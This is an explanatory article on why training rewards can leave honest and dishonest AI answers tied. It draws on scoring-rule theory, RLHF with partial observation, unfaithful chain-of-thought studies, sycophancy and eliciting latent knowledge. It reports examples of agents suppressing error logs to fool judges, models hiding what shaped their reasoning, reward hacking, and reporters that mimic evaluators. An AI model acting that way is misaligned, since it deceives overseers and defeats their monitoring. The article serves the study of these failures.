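# Weak incentives for honesty: when training rewards truthful and untruthful answers equally

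## What does it mean for honesty to be only tied for best?

An AI language model first learns to predict text. Developers then give it questions, score its answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Many scoring schemes are meant to make the model honest, but some only ensure that no dishonest answer scores higher than the honest one. A dishonest answer may still score just as high. Economists call such an incentive weak, as opposed to strict.

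Suppose a model's best guess at a trivia question has a 70% chance of being right. The model can say it is 70% sure of the guess or 99% sure. A program compares the guess with an answer key and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Because the stated confidence doesn't affect the score, both replies average 0.7, even though only the first accurately reports the guess's chance of being right.

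Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe the 1-or-0 correctness reward as the standard choice for training "reasoning models", which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They used it to train a small open model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, after deleting some of the needed passages. The trained model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly. Its calibration error, roughly the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37, exactly the error of a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence. The model was overconfident before training too, with an error of 0.53, so the reward did not create the problem, but it also did not reward the model for stating its confidence accurately.

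### Policy, judge and reward

A policy is the model's rule for answering, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to each question. The judge scores answers in training, and the reward is that score. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a network that imitates people's ratings), another language model, or a program like the one above.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same question and a judge scores each one. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. No step checks whether an answer is honest. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses groups of eight answers. If four are honest and four are not, but all eight earn the same reward, every score equals the average and the update is zero.

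### Honest answers and truthful answers

An honest answer reports what the model believes is most likely true, while a truthful answer is true whatever the model believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define both notions formally using causal diagrams and illustrate the difference with a football referee. The referee relies on assistants who judge offside correctly 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their wrong calls, he is honest but not truthful. A second referee has assistants who never err, but he suspects that someone has bribed them. When they report that a goal was onside, he rules it offside because he believes it was. He is also honest but not truthful, this time because of his own paranoia. Conversely, an answer can be truthful without being honest, as when a liar with false beliefs tells the truth by accident.

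In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief operationally as the answer it gives consistently when asked neutrally. They then ask about the same fact while pressuring the model to say something false, and count a lie when the two answers conflict. Across 27 models available in early 2025, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to know more and, if anything, lie more under pressure, so a test of factual accuracy is a poor substitute for a test of honesty. The method depends on the neutral question drawing out the model's real belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

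The distinction matters for training because a judge usually can't see beliefs. At best it can check whether an answer is true, which is often enough. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a point for each correct one. His best policy is to call whatever he thinks most likely, so rewarding truth gives him a strict incentive to be honest, even though he will sometimes be wrong. Random errors in the review don't necessarily remove this incentive, but errors he can learn to predict do, because he then earns more by matching the review than by saying what he thinks. Training with human judges has this problem.

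### Ties, strict preferences and the reward gap

The reward gap is the expected reward of the honest answer minus that of the best dishonest one:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{honest})] - \max_{a\ \text{dishonest}} \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

Honesty is strictly optimal when Δ is positive. When Δ is zero, as in the trivia example, honesty is only tied for best, or weakly optimal. A negative Δ means the reward favours dishonesty.

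Statisticians worked out this distinction for weather forecasters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way to score stated probabilities that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Such a method, called a scoring rule, takes the stated probability and the outcome and returns a score.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. One rule gives a score of 1 if the report falls on the right side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A report of 0.7 then scores 1 if it rains, so its expected score is 0.7. Reports of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected score. Under Brier's rule, the score is minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The honest report then has an expected score of 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. A report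 of 0.99 has an expected score of about −0.29, because it loses nearly a full point if it doesn't rain.

The table adds a third rule, which pays the forecaster an amount equal to the probability the report gave to the actual outcome. This rule is flawed, although it looks reasonable.

| Rule (true belief 0.7) | Report 0.3 | Report 0.7 | Report 0.99 | Honesty is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if on the right side of 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | tied |
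| Brier (negative squared error) | −0.37 | −0.21 | −0.29 | strictly optimal |
| Stated probability of what happened | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 | worse than exaggerating |

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, list the Brier score as strictly proper. They list the zero-one score, which depends only on whether the forecast is on the right side of 0.5, as proper but not strictly proper.

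They also prove a theorem that explains the ties using a curve of an honest forecaster's expected score at each belief p. A well-behaved rule is proper exactly when it corresponds to a convex curve of this kind, one that never bends downwards. A forecaster who believes p and reports q has an expected score equal to the height, at p, of the line that touches the curve at q. Reports tie where the curve is straight, because they share a touching line. For the Brier score the curve is −p(1−p), which bends everywhere, so each touching line meets it at a single point and any misreport has a strictly lower expected score. For the zero-one score the curve is a V made of two straight pieces. All reports between 0.5 and 1 share one line, so they have the same expected score.

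Whether honesty is tied also depends on what the answer has to report. If the forecaster only has to say "rain" or "no rain", the zero-one rule strictly favors honesty, since the honest answer earns 0.7 on average and the other earns 0.3. The tie appears when someone wants to get a probability from the answer but the reward didn't depend on its exact value.

The same correctness reward can even do harm if researchers read a model's confidence from how often it picks each option, not from a stated number. A model that picks "rain" with probability q then receives an average reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), the third rule in the table, and does best by always picking "rain". *SanSi* (2026) describes a decision model that outputs probabilities over options, and says that the reward "trains the answer, not the probability". Its remedy is to subtract the stated probability from the reward, which makes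 the average update follow the Brier score.

Damani and colleagues break the tie in the trivia example by similar means. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that states its true chance of success p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If p = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70% confidence and about 0.41 for stating 99%. Trained on this reward, the same starting model reached a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA, with an accuracy of 62.1%, about a point lower than before.

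The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it would not have worked in place of the squared error because it has no lower limit. With it, a model with a 30% chance of being right would get about −0.31 on average for an honest reply, but 0 for an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the scheme to rewards for correctness that vary with stated confidence. It reports reward hacking of the confidence score on practical datasets, which suggests that such rewards need careful design in practice too.

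### Ties between answers, ties between policies, and near-ties

The trivia example is a tie between answers, meaning that two replies to the same question earn the same reward. This happens whenever the judge cannot distinguish the replies or does not score the difference. Bottman and Oblomkov use a checker with the first limitation in a task where a model must say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and prove it if it does. When the proof fails, the checker cannot distinguish an honest attempt to prove a provable statement from a bluff about an unprovable one, so both must receive the same reward.

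Two policies can earn the same reward in training even when no two answers to a question do. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Suppose that every training label is right. A policy that gives the true label and a policy that gives the label the engineer would give then answer every training question identically, so they earn the same reward, even though that answer may score strictly higher than the alternative. They differ only after training, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. A strictly proper scoring rule can't break this tie, because it only separates policies that give different answers to a training question.

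In a near-tie, the honest answer earns more reward, but the difference is too small to determine what the model learns. Bottman and Oblomkov study this with a model that reviews Python functions. If the model calls a function buggy and supplies an input on which it fails, a test can confirm the claim and the model receives a reward of r. If it calls the function correct, it receives b without a check, even when the function has a bug. If the model finds failing inputs with probability p, honest effort on a buggy function earns pr on average, while bluffing by calling the function correct earns b. One of their models started with p = 0.735. With r set to 1, a bluff reward of 0.735 would make an exact tie, and a bluff reward of 0.70 would leave honesty ahead by 0.035. In their experiments, runs where honesty had about this kind of small lead first moved towards bluffing, almost completely on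 code, and recovered only later.

Honesty can therefore be strictly optimal in theory but nearly tied with dishonesty in practice. This is also true under the Brier score, where the expected penalty for a misreport is the square of its distance from the true belief. Reporting 0.71 instead of 0.70 worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. Such a small difference hardly matters for a forecast, but it matters more when it is the difference in reward between a real attempt and a bluff.

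A tie differs from a reward that favors dishonesty outright. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the most familiar case of the latter. When a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, "I don't know" scores nothing, while a confident guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3. Abstaining is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case against accuracy-based evaluation. One proposed repair is to deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. If a mistake loses 9 points, the 30% guess has an expected score of −6, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure, since answering and abstaining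 tie at exactly 90%.

When the reward favours dishonesty, more training will probably produce more of it, and the solution is to change the reward. The reward can't be used to predict what the model will learn if honest and dishonest answers score equally, because the outcome then depends on something else about the model or its training.

### When the reward depends on other players

Some training schemes score a model against another model, as in a debate, or by how well its answers match other models' answers. The best answer then depends on what the other models do. The standard concept for such cases in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

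An invented example shows how little it can guarantee to make honesty an equilibrium. Two reviewers check the same program. Half of all programs are buggy, and each reviewer independently reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. Nobody knows the truth, so a payment scheme gives each reviewer 1 whenever their reports agree. If both report honestly, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If only one reports the opposite of what they found, they agree just 32% of the time. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and each reviewer strictly prefers it as long as the other is honest. But if both report the opposite of what they found, they also agree 68% of the time, and neither gains by becoming honest alone. If both write "correct" without looking, they always agree and each earns 1.

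So "honesty is an equilibrium" is a much weaker claim than "every equilibrium is honest". Only the first is true in this game, because one dishonest equilibrium gives the same reward as the honest one and another gives a higher one. A reviewer strictly prefers honesty only if the other reviewer is honest, and this preference reverses if the other lies.

Peer scoring rewards people or models by comparing their reports, and its designers have tried to strengthen the incentive for honesty in stages. In the first schemes described by Liu, Wang and Chen in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2023), truthful reporting is one equilibrium among others. In later schemes, no equilibrium gives a higher reward than the truthful one, but at least one other still ties with it, as they point out in the 2020 conference version. They pursue the stronger goal of making truthful reporting each player's strictly best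 strategy whatever the others do, provided that everyone uses the same strategy on every task. Reports alone can't achieve this, because a group in which everyone inverts their beliefs can produce the same reports as a truthful group facing the opposite facts. Their scheme therefore needs outside information about whether the event in question happens more or less than half the time.

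## When does human feedback reward honest and dishonest answers equally?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train assistants such as ChatGPT, people compare pairs of outputs, and their choices determine the reward. People can judge only what they see, so an honest output and a dishonest one get the same reward if they look the same to the people comparing them.

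### How comparisons become a reward

RLHF starts with a model that can already write reasonable answers. The model produces two outputs for the same task, and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many such comparisons, so that its scores predict people's choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the original model to produce outputs with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version, called the reference model.

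Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they tend to pick the more valuable output but make mistakes, mostly when the two are close. If the outputs have values G and G′, the person picks the first with probability

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta(G-G')\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where β is higher for more reliable judges. With β = 1, a 73% preference for one output corresponds to a lead of 1 point. A 50% preference corresponds to a lead of 0, which is a tie.

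*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same setup, except that the judge sees only part of what the model did. This is already common. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, and a coding agent does much of its work in the background. The judge then has to guess what happened and rate the output based on that guess.

Lang and colleagues collect the guesses in a belief matrix B. Each row stands for something the judge might observe, and each column for a possible history, meaning everything that actually happened during the task. The entries in a row are the probabilities that the judge gives to the histories after that observation. If G lists the true values of the histories, the product BG lists the values that the judge gives to the observations. The probability of preferring observation o to observation o′ becomes

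$$P = \sigma\big(\beta[(BG)(o)-(BG)(o')]\big)$$

This formula depends only on what the judge saw, so two histories that produce the same observation get the same reward. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change this.

### How a tie becomes a reason to hide failures

Their main example is an AI agent that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The judge reads only the log. The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if it tries to install CUDA and fails. It can stop after the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with an extra command that suppresses error messages. If it suppresses the errors and the installation fails, it loses a further r points because the judge dislikes concealment.

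Let r = 1. If the log ends after the drivers, the judge can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. Suppose the judge considers both equally likely.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
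| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | Both installed | 11 | 11 |

Stopping early and hiding a failure produce the same log, so both get a score of −2, the average of their true values (1 for stopping and −5 for hiding a failure). This tie affects an agent that is about to try CUDA and can either log a possible failure or hide it. A logged failure still scores −4, so hiding the failure scores better than logging it, even though its true value is worse.

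If CUDA installs successfully half the time, honest logging has a true value of 3.5 points on average, and the judge scores it the same. Hiding errors has a true value of 3.0, but the judge scores it 4.5. The reward gap is −1, so hiding errors earns one point more reward than honest logging.

Whether hiding or logging earns more reward depends on how strongly the judge suspects a concealed failure. Hiding earns more when the judge assigns such a failure a probability below 5/(5 + r), about 83% here. The two earn the same at that probability, and logging earns more above it. In simulations, the learned policy switched at the threshold the formula gives. Lang and colleagues also show that the problem would disappear if the judge knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, since the judge would then value every policy correctly on average. They call this case unrealistic.

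### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A history's overestimation error is the amount by which the judge overvalues it, or zero if the judge doesn't. Its underestimation error is defined the same way for undervaluing. Lang and colleagues average each error over the histories a policy produces and use these averages to define two ways training can go wrong.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than a reference policy's and the judge also values it more. The agent that hides CUDA errors is an example. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true value is lower too, meaning that it gives up too much value to make a good impression.

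They prove that if a policy is optimal according to the judge but not in truth, at least one of these must occur relative to a truly optimal policy that the judge ranks lower. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The judge's value for a policy minus its true value equals the judge's average overestimation minus its average underestimation. If a worse policy looks better, this difference must be larger for that policy, so overestimation is higher, underestimation is lower, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound: the worse policy must gain at least as much from the judge's errors as it loses in real value. In the CUDA example, hiding loses 0.5 points of real value and gains 1.5 from the judge's errors.

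Overjustification appears in the same example when the installation has only a 10% chance of success. The best policy is then to stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1 point. But a judge who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, so RLHF selects that policy. The agent doesn't lie, but it attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show the judge that it isn't hiding a failure.

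In a second example, the agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a Python library. A successful NumPy installation shows no message by default, though the agent can switch on a long log that the judge would rather not read. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success and the long log carries a 1-point penalty. If the judge's trust is above 30%, the judge assumes that NumPy is probably there, so the agent skips the installation and still gets credit. Below 30%, the agent shows the long log. The truly best policy, installing NumPy without the log, never earns the highest score from the judge, because a quiet success looks the same as skipping the work, while a failure is visible.

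### What can comparisons determine?

One remedy is to give the learning algorithm information about what the judge can see. When a judge praises a short log, the algorithm would then attribute the praise to what the judge believes happened rather than to what actually happened. Whether this works depends on how much information the judge's comparisons contain about the true reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, answer this for a judge who sees everything. They assume unlimited comparisons of complete histories and the choice formula given earlier. Two kinds of change to a reward then leave the data exactly as it was. One is potential shaping, which adds

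$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number, with the same number k for every starting state. Along a history the added terms cancel except for the first, so every total changes by −k. No preference changes, and neither does the best policy.

The other change is to the reward for steps that can never occur in the training environment. This is harmless until someone uses the reward elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues note that in a new environment that leads to very different states, the learnt reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on one solution over others that fit equally well.

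Human error is useful in this analysis because, under the noisy formula, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two outcomes are in reward. If judges always picked the better history, multiplying the whole reward by a positive number would also leave the data unchanged, and the comparisons would give only an order. An order isn't enough to decide whether a small chance of a great outcome is worth the risk of a bad one.

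That depends on the formula being right. Real people may not weigh an option's merits carefully and may lean towards one option by default. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.85. A could be better by 1 point while people lean towards B by 0.15, or A could be worse by 1 point while people lean towards A by 1.85. Both explanations fit the choices equally well, so a larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind won't show which is right.

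### Modelling what the judge sees

With partial observation, the remaining ambiguity can change which policy is best, even if the choice formula is correct and the algorithm knows the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that a list of values G̃ fits the same comparisons as the true list G exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad BG'=0$$

where c is a constant and some reward on individual states generates G′. In the notation of linear algebra, G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the map from state rewards to the values of histories. The condition BG′ = 0 means that the change averages to zero under every belief the judge can form. The judge would make the same choices either way.

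The CUDA example contains such a change. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the judge considers both equally likely, the comparisons determine only the average reward of the two kinds of success, which is 10. The true reward is 10 for each, but 0 for a success with normal logging and 20 for a success with suppressed errors would fit the comparisons equally well. An algorithm that learns 0 and 20 assigns normal logging an average reward of −1.5 and suppression an average of 8, so it trains the agent to suppress errors. Because the comparisons can't identify the true reward, the learned policy can be dishonest even when the algorithm models the judge perfectly.

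Lang and colleagues tested the remedy with a simulated judge whose beliefs they supplied to the algorithm. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, while the version that modelled the judge found it in three. That version failed on the CUDA task with a 50% chance of success and a 50% suspicion of hiding, where it still suppressed errors. The theory also predicts remaining ambiguity in the other CUDA setting, but the algorithm learned the right policy there, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

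In the NumPy example, no ambiguity remains. Logs that the judge can read with certainty determine the value of stopping after Python, and subtraction then gives the value of a quiet success. So hidden outcomes make the reward unidentifiable only if other observations don't supply the missing equations.

These were toy problems with a few states, and the method needs a full list of the judge's beliefs. If no ambiguity remains, small errors in that list cause only small errors in the learned values. But nobody holds beliefs about every sequence of computer states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the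 algorithm were given these viewers' beliefs, it could treat their praise as evidence that grasping is good.

In this version, the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs across all observations span the combinations of features that can occur. Developers don't know a person's real list of features either, but Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every pattern of values and feedback that the exact one allows. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model, though the paper is theoretical and this proposal is preliminary.

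Another approach is to reduce what the agent can hide. Li and colleagues train a second model, a monitor, to read the agent's full record and report deception. A verifier checks each report and penalizes the agent if the report is correct. With a perfect verifier, every deceptive policy does strictly worse than an honest optimal one if the expected penalty exceeds what deception gains from the judge's errors. In the CUDA example, the expected penalty would have to exceed 1.5 points. The result still holds if the verifier makes some mistakes. On a role-playing task with small open models, the method reduced deception 26.0% better than the strongest alternative tested. The monitor needs access to the full record, which the human judge in the CUDA example did not have.

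### When only the final answer counts

Honest and dishonest replies can also get the same reward when the judge sees the whole reply but scores only part of it. The standard correctness reward for reasoning models depends only on the final answer. Two replies with the same correct answer therefore get the same reward, even if one explains how the model reached it and the other gives a derivation made up afterwards.

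*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that this could explain why models sometimes search for an answer that passes a check when the question asks them to derive it. Guessing and checking gets more reward than giving up, and the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. The paper offers this as a conjecture and doesn't include the training experiment that would test it.

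*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or supports it. The researchers trained a small open model on 40 reasoning tasks and scored its reasoning before and after. To test causal importance, they cut the reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. A score near zero means the model had in effect settled on its answer before it started to reason. To test sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and checked whether another model would reach the same conclusion with and without seeing the question.

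Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Tasks with higher scores at the start also tended to have higher scores at the end, with rank correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

Neither score measures honesty directly, since reasoning can be vague or unnecessary without being false. But when a model presents a derivation as the source of its answer and the derivation played no part, it wrongly describes how it reached the answer, and the reward doesn't penalize this. The problem can be reduced without giving up accuracy. When Yu and colleagues added either score to the reward, the reasoning improved on both scores and accuracy stayed about the same.

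### How often does stated reasoning match what moved the model?

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is honest by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that the user favours option C. If the model switches to C, its reasoning should mention the note. Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When they trained a model in settings where it could exploit a flaw in the reward, its reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

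In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When hints changed their answers, the models acknowledged them at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training type and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will often miss the acknowledgment.

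These percentages depend on how the cases are scored. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test can also be fairly criticized, because an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by sampling the reasoning repeatedly and checking whether any sample mentions the hint. For a hint attributed to a professor, one small model's rate of mentioning it rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples, which suggests that single samples often leave it out. The other two models stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra samples made little difference, so those omissions are harder to excuse as mere incompleteness.

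The problem also occurs without planted hints. Models sometimes answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and justify each answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes details of ordinary prompts to see what affects a model's decision. It finds further cases where the reasoning is unfaithful or omits important parts of the decision.

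The risk of rewarding good reasoning everywhere, as Yu and colleagues did, is that a judge can only reward reasoning that looks good. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Chua and Evans in which models trained with rewards for their whole chain of thought preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones, across every model and cue tested. Models trained on outcomes alone were better at mentioning the cue. Rewarding honest and dishonest answers equally may be better than using a reward that favours plausible but unfaithful reasoning.

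OpenAI follows this logic and aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought, so that people can keep using them to monitor its models. Even so, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. When training doesn't reward the chain of thought, the model has no incentive to make it misleading or to keep it informative.

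### Sycophancy is not a tie

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, is different because the judge sees the dishonest answer and prefers it. Suppose raters compare a correct reply with one that endorses the user's false belief, and 60% of them choose the agreeable one. With β = 1, the fitted reward for the honest reply is about 0.41 lower than for the agreeable one. In this case, an evaluation simulator, which answers by predicting what the judge will mark correct, earns strictly more reward than an honest model. If 50% chose the agreeable reply, the two would tie, and at 40% the honest reply would lead by about 0.41.

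Models can be extremely agreeable. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 medical study in which models complied with illogical requests up to 100% of the time. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. A reward for agreement would produce both behaviors, though neither case proves that human comparisons were the sole cause.

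RLHF doesn't always shift models towards agreement over correctness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, stresses that the shift depends on the bias in the comparison data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies the form of rater bias that makes the learned reward favour agreement.

Persuasive errors that look better than the truth belong with sycophancy. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. Showing raters more wouldn't always help. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from misjudging consequences, since a rater may see the whole answer and still fail to predict how acting on it will turn out.

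A remedy for sycophancy has to change the reward or limit its effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF solution without becoming more sycophantic than the base model. Any sycophancy already in the base model can remain.

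## Can feedback on answers alone guarantee an honest model?

Feedback on answers alone doesn't guarantee an honest model, even if developers ask only questions they can check and mark every answer correctly. Those conditions remove the hidden failures and flattery that cause trouble in RLHF. But an evaluation simulator, which predicts the judge's marks, still earns the same reward in training as an honest model, as in the earlier code-labelling example.

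*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name, usually shortened to ELK. Latent knowledge here means information that a model has but the people questioning it lack. The paper's argument is informal, but Friedl and colleagues have since turned it into theorems.

### The diamond and the camera

In the original example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, called the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would rate highly.

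Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera to keep showing a diamond. Either way, the footage would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have produced that footage without modeling the swap or the tampering, so the information must be somewhere in its calculations. The developers want to extract it by asking whether the diamond is still there.

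To do this, they add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions and can draw on the predictor's calculations. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will then answer honestly in cases that people can't judge.

Training could produce either of two reporters, a direct translator or an evaluation simulator. To describe them precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of facts in which the probability of each fact depends on others. The predictor's network might record what is at every point in space, while the person's network has one entry for where the diamond is. The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's network and reports the answer in the person's terms. The evaluation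 simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Evaluation simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Thief takes it in full view | No | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Undetectable swap | No | "No" | "Yes" | None |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. Both reporters match every label, so both have zero loss and the labels don't distinguish them. If the footage ever fools the person who writes the labels, the evaluation simulator copies the mistake and gets a lower loss than the other reporter.

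### Do harder training questions help?

An obvious response is to add questions that the two reporters answer differently. Christiano and colleagues look for such questions in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a situation where that method would fail.

The builder might ask a trusted operator to run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, and the direct translator gets it right. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws also gets it right, even though it will fail later, when the AI uses an attack based on physics that no person knows.

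AI assistants could teach people more physics, so that the operator can stage harder attacks and label them correctly. The breaker replies that explaining a piece of knowledge to people may take far more computation than learning it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs little more computation than ordinary training. Within that limit, the vault's AI may still know things that the assisted people don't.

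The builder's last idea is for people to adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage. That model might not include the concept of a diamond, in which case people could use it to label only the footage.

Each of these proposals gives the developers a better judge, but the reporter can learn to simulate that judge. Christiano and colleagues conclude that developers probably need to use information beyond the reporter's behaviour. They consider penalties on the reporter's complexity, computing time and other features of its structure, but find a possible counterexample to each.

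### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to describe training. These are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, decision nodes represent the model's choices, and utility nodes represent the reward. An arrow into a decision node shows what the model can see when it decides.

The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives a question along with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and gives an answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each of them. The reward depends on the question, the answer and the measurements, but no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no sunshine readings. The model may be able to infer from the measurements that the sun was shining, but the developers can't reward it for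 being right about that.

A change in circumstances is a change in the probabilities at some node. For example, the reports might start to come from a hotter country, raising the average temperature from 10°C to 20°C, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for every such change, and call the agent robustly capable if every one of those policies is optimal. Suppose the developers check answers about wind against a different weather station. When the gauge jams, a robustly capable agent stops repeating "no wind" and estimates the wind from its other readings and from how often it is windy.

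An encouraging proof shows that a model's best guess will be the true answer if its observations are enough to settle the question and it is capable enough across changes in circumstances. Honest and truthful policies are then the same, so rewarding true answers rewards honesty. The problem remains for questions that the developers can't mark.

Those questions are a problem because a training environment can fit more than one goal. Let U be the reward that the developers use and Ũ some other goal. The environment is ambiguous between them if both have the same optimal policies in all the circumstances that training covers. In other circumstances, every optimal policy for Ũ may still do very badly on U.

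An agent that learned Ũ would then show goal misgeneralisation, meaning that it does as well as possible on U in training and afterwards pursues a different goal just as competently. A weather model that gives wrong answers in a hot country because it can't handle high temperatures has a different problem, a lack of ability.

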